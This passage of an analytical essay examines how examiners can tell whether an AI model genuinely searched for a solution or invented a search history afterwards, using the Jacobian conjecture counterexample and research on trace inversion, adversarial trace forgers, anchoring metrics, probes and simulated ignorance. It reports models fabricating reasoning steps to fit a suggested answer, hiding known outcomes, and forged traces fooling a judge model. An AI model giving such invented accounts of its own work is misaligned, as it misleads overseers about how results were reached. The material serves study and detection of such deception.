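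Searches leave detours like these, and the fact that the choice of degree appears in the trace is encouraging. But whoever abridged the trace presumably had the finished proof, so the two documents are not independent. An unedited, dated trace would support the same inference much better.

The abridgement also makes other inferences uncertain. Shankar's observation about how much of the trace went into counterexamples depends on what the editors removed. If they cut several failed attempts to prove the conjecture, the model would look better at guessing the right answer than it was. An outsider can't tell how long the model spent on each approach, whether the thoughts are in their original order, or whether the model tried approaches that the trace doesn't mention. Statistical tests on the wording would partly measure the editors' work. Timothy Gowers adds that a lot of additional thinking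 could lie behind each step the model writes down. A complete trace might not show that thinking either.

In this case, the missing material matters little for judging whether the model copied a finished disproof, since nobody knows of an earlier one. It matters more for judging how much the model took from related work. The companion paper traces crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians, and Victor Wang thinks the trace probably shows that the model used two papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Melanie Matchett Wood notes that the model's proof doesn't properly cite such work. If a human had left out those citations, readers would take it as a sign that the author had found the ideas independently, because professional rules require people to cite what influenced them. Readers can't draw that conclusion about a model trained on much of the literature.

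Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources. This is slightly too harsh, because OpenAI said it had given the model a collection of Erdős problems and published success rates on this problem for different amounts of computation. The success rates, like runs of a restored copy, can show what a model can find but not what happened the first time. An examiner would also need the prompts to know how much help the model had at the start.

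### A counterexample without a search

The record for the Jacobian conjecture is much thinner. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If it is a nonzero constant, one can undo the map in a small region around any point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form, was that one can then undo the whole map using polynomials.

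On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A computer algebra program can check this in seconds.

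No transcript of the search seems to have appeared. Shortly after the announcement, Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reported that neither the prompts nor the model's output were public. In September, van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it had not been at all clear how Alpöge found the map, only that he had used Fable. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that it took more than a one-line prompt. If so, a person may have made some of the important choices.

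Examiners therefore have the answer but no record of how anyone reached it. Within weeks, other people had found several good ways to derive the same map.

### Several routes to one map

Two days after the announcement, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) tried to make the result look less miraculous. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must vanish, but a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

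The full derivation on Tao's blog, What's new, starts from the fact that a linear expression times a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear expression, so the multiplication is three-to-one. But if the two expressions share no root and their scale is fixed, a small change in the cubic determines the small change in each expression. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

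The remaining step is to cut the construction down to three dimensions without breaking it. There are essentially three kinds of cut, and for one of them, the pairs of expressions form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. The resulting map is the same as Alpöge's, apart from trivial changes of variable.

Tao wanted to understand the map, and the post doesn't claim that Fable found it this way. But a reader could easily think it did, because each step prepares for the next. Someone without the answer would have had no particular reason to start by multiplying polynomials.

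Van den Essen set out to show how a person could have found Alpöge's map with elementary mathematics, and he says openly where knowing the map helped him. Its third coordinate is *x*(2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*). His former student Stefan Maubach pointed out that a coordinate of an invertible map can't split into factors like this. That reminded van den Essen of the polynomial *x* + *x*²*y*, and he chose *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* as his own third coordinate while "looking at Alpöge's example".

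From there he makes the simplest choice at every stage. He assumes the other two coordinates contain *z* only to the first power, then picks simple forms for their coefficients, one of which involves 1 + λ*xy* with λ unknown. Requiring the determinant to be constant eventually gives 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3. The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

Each of van den Essen's choices is reasonable, and after the third coordinate he never has to reverse one. That would be suspicious in an account of a real search, since the simplest choice often fails. His judgement would also have ruled out one correct option, because he had assumed that extending *x* + *x*²*y* itself to a three-dimensional counterexample was too much to hope for. Once he had the map, a single substitution showed that this extension is possible.

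A third explanation is geometric. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits David Speyer with observing on 23 July that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao extends this idea to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two.

Claude suggested another possible origin for the solution. In a conversation that j2kun quotes in a forum thread, Claude judged that the "seed" was "almost certainly" an older example by the Russian mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin. That example uses ratios of polynomials, so it doesn't disprove the conjecture, and another commenter understood from Tao that there was still a gap between it and the solution. Vitushkin's work may well have been in the training data, and Claude's guess may be right, but Claude made it without remembering the search. A third commenter quotes Claude as finding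 it strange to admire something "I did and can't remember doing".

These explanations can all be mathematically correct because they explain the same map, but they can't all describe how Fable found it, and perhaps none of them does. When an agent gives a convincing route to its solution, the examiner learns that such a route exists, but such routes also exist for solutions that somebody else found.

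### Having a model write the route

In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit, who is not a mathematician, tried to make up for the missing reasoning trace. SonOfLilit showed the counterexample to one copy of Fable and asked it to write directions for finding the counterexample without giving it away. A second copy, which hadn't seen the counterexample in its session, then tried to follow the directions. If the second copy succeeded too easily, the first removed details. If the second copy failed, the first read its status report, worked out where the second had gone wrong, and changed the directions.

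The second copy eventually found a counterexample. Its directions were to look in three dimensions rather than two, look for a map that is three-to-one rather than two-to-one, and ignore two standard ways of simplifying the problem. They also included a suggestion to combine two functions whose determinants cancel. SonOfLilit stopped at bedtime and thought the directions could have been even simpler.

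In the companion paper, Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, which gives a way to think about how much these directions helped. A hint of *k* bits can save the expert from trying up to 2^*k* possibilities, so ten well-chosen yes-or-no hints could replace about a thousand attempts. Even a one-bit hint, such as to try disproving the conjecture, can be valuable. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, but it never occurred to him to try that.

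SonOfLilit's experiment therefore shows that certain hints are enough for Fable to find the map. It doesn't show that Alpöge's prompts contained those hints or that Fable thought of them in July. The first copy chose the hints to lead to the known answer and kept revising them until they did.

The second copy did still search. It followed the directions without seeing the counterexample, probably took some wrong turns, and could have described them honestly. Its logs would have matched that account, and its steps would have been possible with what it knew. An examiner who read only its reasoning trace might reasonably conclude that Fable had found the counterexample by itself. She would have to see the prompt and find out who wrote it to learn that the directions came from someone who knew the answer.

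## What it costs a language model to invent a search history

The second copy of Fable did more work than most fakers would. A recipient that only needs to pass an interview can skip the search and invent an account of one, which takes a language model seconds. How much more work it has to do depends on whether the examiner will check that the dead ends in the account are real.

### Four sources of dead ends

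Suppose someone gives a language model Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and asks it to make up an account of the search that found it. The model needs some failed approaches, and it can get them in four ways, ordered here from least to most work.

A language model inventing a search history can look up known failures. It could claim, for instance, to have started from Vitushkin's older example, which falls short of disproving the conjecture. Finding such a failure takes one literature search, but the supply of published failures is limited. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that papers present the final idea and leave out the attempts that failed. An examiner can also discount failures that everyone in the field knows about.

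A language model can invent dead ends by altering a solution it already has so that it fails. For example, the third coordinate of Alpöge's map is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. If the 3 is changed to a 2, the determinant is still −2 at the origin but is 234 at (1, 1, 0), so it is no longer constant and the map no longer works. A computer can check this in seconds. The model can make almost unlimited true dead ends this way, but they all lie close to the answer. A searcher might hit a few of them near the end of a search, but an agent whose failures all differ from the solution by one coefficient probably started from the solution.

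A language model can invent a dead end by predicting what would fail. Tao argued that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map, so a model that never ran a brute-force search could fairly safely claim that it ran one and found nothing.

Or the model can try the alternatives, for example by running that brute-force search for an hour and reporting what happened. Each trial takes roughly as much work as it would have taken the searcher, but it gives the model incidental details that are hard to get any other way, such as how far the program got before it ran out of memory.

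### Ten trials out of a thousand

If a search took 1,000 attempts at one dollar each and the examiner asks about ten of them, a recipient can try those ten for $10, or 1% of the cost of the search. By Spence's condition, the interview deters recipients only if passing is worth less than $10 to them.

Real experiments give similar proportions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 machine-learning experiments that took 171,862 hours on H100s, a type of AI chip. Of these, 480 tested changes to the training of the same small language model and took 8,572 hours in total. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) prices an hour on this chip at $2.50. At that price, the 480 experiments cost about $21,400, and ten average ones cost about $450, or 2% of the total. Experiments in another group, which trained a larger model to write code, averaged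 about $1,000 each, so the cost depends on which dead ends the examiner asks about.

The 1% figure assumes that the recipient learns the questions while it still has time to run the trials. If the examiner instead picks ten attempts at random and wants the answers immediately, the recipient has to prepare without knowing which ten will come up. To know the answers to eight of them on average, it must have tried 800 of the 1,000, at a cost of $800. After 900 trials, its chance of having covered all ten is 35%.

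Unpredictable questions alone don't increase the work of inventing a search history. A recipient that receives them on Monday and can answer on Friday still needs to run only ten trials. A time limit alone doesn't help either if the questions have leaked. The limit also has to be shorter than a single trial, because ten trials run in parallel take no longer than one. In the football problem, a trial takes about a minute, so no reasonable limit would prevent a recipient from running all ten. Time limits are much better suited to large machine-learning experiments. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) notes that writing candidate code can be quick, while running it can take hours, days or even decades of chip time.

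The originator faces the same limit, and few people remember the details of attempt 637 without their notes. If the examiner asks only about memorable attempts, a recipient has fewer attempts to prepare for.

Answers to open questions are easier to fake than answers to specific ones. When the examiner asks only "what else did you try?", the recipient can choose failures that take no effort to find. Asking about particular approaches removes that choice, but it also gives the recipient a list of what to try.

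Language models have also made repeating a search much cheaper. Jaffe and Sherburn had human experts and language models direct experiments on the same open-ended research tasks, while a coding agent did the programming. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary. A run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, and the model used computing power for experiments more efficiently than the best expert on each task. A recipient with such a model might repeat an expert's whole search for about 3% of the expert's cost.

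### Predicting results without running experiments

A time limit does little to stop a recipient that can predict an experiment's result without running it. Language models can make such predictions to some extent, especially after training on past results.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could pick which of two competing ideas from AI papers had performed better. Ordinary language models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was further trained on 6,000 older pairs and could search earlier papers chose correctly 77% of the time. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five specialists scored 48.9%.

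The specialists who did best on each topic scored 60.0%, getting only two fewer pairs right than the system. That score overstates their accuracy, because Wen and colleagues selected them by their scores on those same pairs. On unpublished projects, whose results could not have been in its training data, the system scored 63.6%.

Later experiments produced similar figures. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model that chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. They left out pairs with nearly equal results, which would presumably have been harder. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 61.5% accuracy for models that compared two machine-learning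 programs after reading an analysis of the data.

An interview can lose most of its value as evidence if a recipient can predict results this accurately. Suppose the examiner names two approaches from the search and asks which worked better, and an originator remembers correctly 90% of the time. If the questions are independent, ten correct answers favor an originator over a recipient who guesses by a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 360. The ratio falls to about 32 if the recipient predicts correctly 63.6% of the time, and to less than 5 if it does so 77% of the time.

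Predicting only that an approach failed is even easier, because most approaches fail. In the AI project on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, all 650 first-round conjectures failed.

Predicting the size of an effect is harder, and the searcher still has an advantage there. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 predict the results of untried changes, with and without the records of earlier experiments in the same setting. Across five settings, the records raised the average agreement between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a setting where the aim was to make a model produce text faster, the records cut the average error from 13.2 to 1.3 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one).

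A more capable model did not make up for missing records. When Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one setting, the weakest model with the records scored 0.64 and the strongest without them scored 0.62. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest effort improved it to 0.89.

So an examiner who has unpublished results can learn more by asking how large an effect was than by asking whether it was good or bad. But general knowledge is sometimes enough to predict the size. For one change to a training method, the model without records predicted that performance would worsen by 0.035 units, and it worsened by 0.036. A recipient who gets the originator's records along with the solution has the same advantage as the originator.

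Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their tasks. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by October 2030. These models could see earlier results from the same run, so a recipient without those results would probably do worse.

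Predictions outside machine learning are less reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. Many of the questions required a number or an explanation, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones for choosing between two ideas. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

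The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they were right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models scored about 20% either way. An expert faking a search could report the failures he felt sure of and say "I don't know" about the rest. A model that can't tell its good predictions from its bad ones will also report false failures, and an examiner who tests a few of them may catch it. This weakness may not extend to machine learning, where Zheng and colleagues found that models' confidence matched their accuracy well.

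### Many histories for one answer

A recipient needs only a believable history of a solution, not the true one. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) explains why there are so many believable histories. It distinguishes *reasoning*, the process that led someone to an action, from *rationalization*, an explanation constructed after learning what the action was. For example, suppose a customer orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would be a better reason to order water, while "I like orange juice" explains the choice.

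Their method checks an explanation by hiding the action and asking a model to predict it from the situation and the explanation. They used it to choose explanations that would help a model imitate what particular people said in conversations. The resulting imitations were closer to the person's real words than those based on ordinary rationalizations in 54.7% of the comparisons that had a winner.

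An explanation can pass this check and still be false. For example, the customer may dislike orange juice but have ordered it because the café had run out of everything else. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a useful explanation doesn't have to be the person's actual reasoning. They did not test their method on mathematics or code. SonOfLilit's directions for the Jacobian counterexample would do well on a similar check, whether or not Fable first found the map that way.

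The number of possible histories grows quickly. A student could have tried five failed measures of consistency in any of 120 orders before arriving at the standard deviation. If he could have chosen those five from 20 plausible failures, there are almost 1.9 million possible sequences. All of them end in the same formula, so the examiner can't tell from the formula which one happened.

### Models trained to write the missing trace

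Companies that sell access to reasoning models often hide the reasoning traces and show only the answer, sometimes with a short summary. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) studied whether someone could write substitute traces good enough to train another model on. Their method, Trace Inversion, trains a model to produce *answer-first traces*, which are reasoning traces written by a model that already has the answer.

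The test used DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning traces are visible, so the invented traces could be compared with the originals. The real traces averaged 6,131 tokens. An ordinary model asked for a trace wrote about 1,000. After training on traces from a much weaker reasoning model, it wrote 4,972 tokens (81% of the real length) when given the problem, the answer and a summary of R1's reasoning, and 5,434 when given only the problem and answer.

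Zhang and colleagues also scored the token overlap between the real and invented traces from 0 to 100. The trained model scored about 53 with the summary and 49 without it. The untrained model's short traces scored 35 to 38, presumably because any two texts about the same problem share many words. So an invented trace that scores 53 is still far from a reconstruction of the original.

The invented traces were usually clean forward reasoning, while R1's own traces often included backtracking and dead ends. Training on the invented traces sometimes worked better. In one comparison, a model trained on them solved 74.1% of a set of mathematics problems, while a model trained on the real traces solved 72.2%. But a clean trace is a serious problem for a recipient whose examiner is asking about dead ends.

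A newer method imitates the style of real traces more closely. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained a generator to write traces like those of the Qwen family of models, then trained it against a second model that tried to tell its traces from real ones. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that each trace was genuine. Real traces averaged 0.66. The generator's averaged 0.54 after ordinary training and 0.68 after adversarial training. When the second model chose the best of four invented traces, the average rose to 0.82.

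The judge rated fake traces as more genuine than real ones, so its scores are a poor measure of whether a trace is genuine. Even real traces averaged only 0.66, which is not a confident score. Wang, the sole author, relied on this one judge, and its scores also determined when the adversarial training stopped. The paper links to a service that supplies such traces, so there may be a commercial interest in good results. It would be worth repeating the test with other judges, including people who know the subject.

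Neither method was designed to invent failures. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) comes closer. Its 1,170 synthetic research histories, built backwards from finished papers and proposals, include literature searches, notes and rejected ideas. One model writes the history without seeing the final proposal, while another that has seen it checks that no conclusion appears too early. The checks also reject a history in which the agent searches for a paper by its full title before coming across that title.

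Such a history could avoid many of the ordering mistakes that expose a careless faker. Guo warns that the histories may still be tidier than real research and contain too little unsuccessful exploration. Their median length is 134 messages, and generating and checking them takes a lot of resources.

### Training once and faking many times

Training a model to invent traces is mostly a one-time expense. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 example traces and eight A100s, an older type of AI chip. Generating a 5,434-token trace would then cost about 2.4 cents at the $4.50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4 mini. A smaller model would probably be cheaper.

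Suppose training the model costs $5,000 and generating each fake costs two cents. A student who trains the model himself to make one fake pays $5,000.02, which is more than passing most examinations is worth to him. A business that sells 10,000 fakes can cover its costs by charging about 52 cents each. Someone who downloads the trained model pays only two cents per fake. The same applies to models that predict experimental results, such as the small one that Mule and colleagues trained.

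An examiner should therefore compare the value of passing with the effort needed to produce one more fake. The difficulty of developing the method protects her only until somebody shares or sells it, and Zhang and colleagues have already released their code.

### A convincing style and a true dead end

Overlap and authenticity scores don't measure whether the dead ends in a trace are true. A language model can write "doubling the learning rate made training unstable after 400 steps" for a small fraction of a cent. (The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each step of training.) Checking that claim requires a training run. An average run in the group of 480 experiments cost about $45, roughly 1,800 times as much as an entire invented trace.

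Readers can't reliably tell from the text whether an idea has been tested. Li and Chen had a judge compare 26 research ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. Reading only the final texts, the judge rated the untested version higher in ten pairs. Letting the judge look up related papers did not solve the problem.

Specific claims are harder to get right than vague ones. "Higher learning rates made training less stable" is true so often that a recipient can say it without running anything. The claim about 400 steps is riskier to invent, although an examiner has to allow for variation between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this variation by repeating 24 experiments nine times each, and an examiner could likewise repeat a few of the claimed failures.

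## Telling an invented search history from a real one

Rerunning claimed dead ends is slow and expensive, so it would help to detect an invented history from the reasoning trace alone. Asking another model whether a trace sounds genuine is not enough, because the judge in Wang's TraceForge experiment gave even forgeries from the first stage of training an average score not far below that of real traces. More careful methods look in the text or inside the model for signs that the writer already had the answer. So far they work better on averages over thousands of traces than on the single trace an examiner usually has.

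### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Developers often have good answers to train a model on but no reasoning to go with them. They can show a model the question and the answer and have it write the reasoning in between, as in Trace Inversion. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures of *anchoring*, its term for how much such reasoning depends on the answer.

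*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the trace. It excludes common words and words from the question, and gives rare words more weight. A recipient can lower it just by choosing different words.

*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much easier the trace is to predict for a model that can see the answer. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The *entropy* of those probabilities, written *H*, measures the model's uncertainty. It is 0 bits if the model is sure of the next token and 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely. The measure is the average drop in entropy when the answer is visible:

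trajectory anchoring = average of [*H*(next token | question, trace so far) − *H*(next token | question, answer, trace so far)]

If the entropy at some point in the trace is 2.0 bits without the answer and 1.4 bits with it, the drop there is 0.6 bits. The definition averages this drop over every token in the trace, but Peng and colleagues measured it at only five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, to save computation.

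*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much easier the trace makes the answer to predict. Suppose the answer's tokens average 2 bits of surprise each for a model that has seen only the question, and 1.5 bits for a model that has also read the trace. The trace has removed a quarter of the surprise, so the score is 25%. This measure suits open-ended requests, where many responses are possible. It would help much less on a mathematics problem, because an honest derivation also makes the answer easy to predict by the end.

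### Telling a model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, write traces for answers to chat requests under three conditions. In the first, they asked for reasoning that led to the answer. In the second, they sternly told the model not to reveal the answer early. In the third, the model wrote an abstract outline and then followed it. The scores below are averages on a scale where 0 is the score of traces written without the answer and 50 is the midpoint of the methods compared.

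| How the model wrote the trace | Answer words in the trace | Drop in uncertainty | Answer given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| From an abstract outline | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.7. Before rescaling, the average drop in entropy rose from 0.315 to 0.347. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, an instruction they can obey only by keeping the bear in mind. The comparison is a conjecture about the cause, and the effect may not be general, since the score rose only from 49.6 to 50.4 when they repeated the test on the larger Qwen3-8B.

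The outline worked much better. Trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3, even though the model could still see the answer while it wrote both the outline and the trace. Each step in the outline has a label, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out the content, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5".

Peng and colleagues wanted better training data, but a recipient could use the same method to write a more convincing search history, with the backtracking planned in advance. Peng and colleagues also trained a model to write traces from outlines. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 500 traces per method for how answer-driven they looked. The trained model's traces averaged 2.70, compared with 3.56 for traces from a plain request.

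### From averages to a single trace

An examiner can't classify a single trace from these averages. Peng and colleagues label a trace "authentic reasoning" if it scores below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, and 38% of the traces from the plain request qualified even though the model had the answer. That figure isn't quite a miss rate, because the cut-off of 50 comes from the methods they were comparing, not from a sample of known originators. Measuring false alarms would also require such a sample.

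The score for a single trace is also noisy because it averages only five points. One might fall in the middle of a formula, where the next token is obvious, and another just before the trace first mentions the answer.

The traces at the zero point may also make the separation look better than it is. The model wrote them without seeing the answer, but Peng and colleagues then scored them against a different model's response, which the traces were not leading to. An originator's trace leads to its own answer, so knowing that answer should make the trace somewhat easier to predict, even though nobody gave the originator the answer. Real originators would therefore probably score above 0.

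To use the method, an examiner needs the full trace, the answer, and access to a model's next-token probabilities. Ideally this is the model that wrote the trace, since the answer may affect another model's uncertainty differently. She can't get the full trace for the best-known commercial systems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. She can't use a rewritten summary instead, such as the one OpenAI released for the unit distance proof.

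The method would probably also miss a recipient that learned the solution in training. Trajectory anchoring compares the same model with and without access to the answer. If the model has memorised the answer, showing it may change little, so the score could be low even though the model never searched.

### Following a trace to its end

An easier test needs only the text. The examiner removes the final answer, gives the rest to a model, and checks whether the model reaches the same answer. Invented reasoning often fails this test. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes 26,584 traces that a model wrote to explain students' wrong answers. A judge rated 67.3% of them fully realistic, but only 42.9% led a second model back to the student's answer.

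A recipient can run this test before the examiner does. At a success rate of 42.9%, it would need to write between two and three traces on average to get one that passes. Steps that lead to a correct solution should also be easier to write than steps that lead to a particular mistake.

The examiner could also change the question and check whether the procedure in the trace still gives the right result. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that this check rejected 83.6% of wrong traces on school arithmetic problems, but also 45.5% of correct ones. A rejection therefore multiplies the odds that a trace is wrong by only 1.84. Even a perfect check would test only whether the reasoning is sound, and a recipient can invent sound reasoning.

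### Models that pretend not to know

Forecasting research has tested on a large scale whether a model can set aside an answer it already has. Researchers would like to measure how well a model predicts events by using past ones, whose outcomes they can check. But the model may have read about those outcomes in training, so some researchers tell it to ignore everything after a certain date.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 were settled before any model's training data ended, and 276 after every model's training data had ended. Li and colleagues graded the models' probabilities by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

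The models did much better on the events they could have read about. Telling them to use only what was known before 2023 closed just 48% of the performance gap between those events and the ones they really didn't know about. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder for a model to suppress.

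When the models had to reason step by step under the instruction, an automated audit found no reference to later events in 98.8% of traces from models trained specifically for reasoning and 98.2% of traces from the others. The reasoning models still kept a larger advantage than the others on events they could have read about, 0.097 Brier points against 0.067.

For example, a Gemini model had to estimate the chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It noted that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, and answered 4%. A reader can't tell from the trace whether the lower number came from sensible caution or from knowledge that there was no ceasefire.

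A clean trace is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Even if every trace from an originator were clean, a recipient's would be clean about 98% of the time, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1.02. Slips are more informative. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, another Gemini model gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it was supposed to know nothing about. But slips occur in only one or two of every hundred traces, so an examiner can't count on finding one.

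The gap might also be explained by the later questions being harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's ended around the end of the year, so only DeepSeek could have read the outcomes. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so DeepSeek's lead wasn't due to better forecasting in general.

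Human forecasters also found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. Without that result, two models and three months of questions would be weak evidence.

Li and colleagues detected the hidden knowledge by comparing scores on hundreds of questions. An examiner could similarly check, across a model's whole record, whether it solves problems with published solutions far more often than equally hard problems without them. That would show the model tends to rely on published solutions, but not whether it did so in a particular case.

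### Working backwards from a suggested answer

An examiner with access to the language model itself, and not only to its text, can record and alter its *activations*, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this access to catch a model inventing a step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they describe asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, while mentioning that they had got 4 by hand. The model couldn't compute the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the answer of 4. When the researchers traced which activations had influenced which, they found that the suggested 4 had helped to produce the 0.8. The model had worked backwards to a number that would give the suggested answer, then written the steps forwards. (The cosine is really about 0.76,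 so the correct answer is 3.)

Tracing activations like this takes expert work on each example. It takes less work to use a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something about a model from its activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint might be a remark that an expert favoured option B, or a tag marking B as correct.

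They asked each question with and without the hint. If the model chose B only with the hint, they counted the answer as *motivated* by it. If it chose B both times, they counted the answer as *aligned* with the hint. An examiner faces a similar problem when an agent had access to a solution but might have found it anyway.

Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes predicted motivated answers with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model, hint type and question set. If the probes' scores are roughly bell-shaped with equal spread, an AUC of 0.82 allows a cut-off that misses 26% of motivated answers and wrongly flags 26% of the rest. At 0.65, both error rates are about 39%. A flag from such a probe multiplies the odds that the hint changed the answer by between 1.5 and 2.9, which is less than a single well-chosen interview question can.

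Probes on the activations at the end of the trace distinguished motivated answers from aligned ones better than GPT-5 nano did from reading the whole trace. But GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. For two of the three models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time at the end of the trace, compared with 20–25% for guessing. They had removed traces that openly mentioned an expert's hint or a tag. On one set of questions, accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell close to chance in the middle and recovered to 95% near the end, so an examiner's result can depend on which part of the trace they probe.

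This comes close to detecting that someone supplied an answer. But every prompt in this test contained a hint, so the result doesn't show that a probe can distinguish a model that received a hint from one that didn't.

### Separating recall from reasoning

An answer recalled from training, unlike a hint, does not appear in the prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such answers in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* by training each model to associate particular multiple-choice questions with a wrong option, then asking it those questions and letting it reason. In other runs, they skipped this training and added a misleading remark to the end of the model's reasoning trace, such as a claim that a reliable expert favoured option B.

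Altering either a model's memory or its written reasoning changed some of the answers, so the final answer depended on both. The researchers also planted one wrong answer in memory and suggested a different one through a remark in the written reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 followed the remark 37.8% of the time and the planted memory 38.1% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues planted an answer in a model, the model sometimes wrote a trace that argued for it. This happened more often in models trained to imitate another model's traces than in models trained by rewarding correct answers, and less often in larger models. These models were strictly recipients of the answer, and they produced a plausible derivation without anyone asking them to fake one.

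Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that controlled whether it answered from memory. They focused on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and picked the 5% whose activations best predicted the outcome. When they replaced those activations with ones from a copy that had no planted memory, the model gave its original answer in 87.2% of cases. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen heads restored that answer in only 5.3%.

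This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activations changed the answer, but it is harder to turn into a test of origin. The experiment needed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and two copies that differed only in the planted answer. If a commercial model learned a proof from an old paper, nobody has a copy trained on the same data without that paper.

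### Training models to start from the answer

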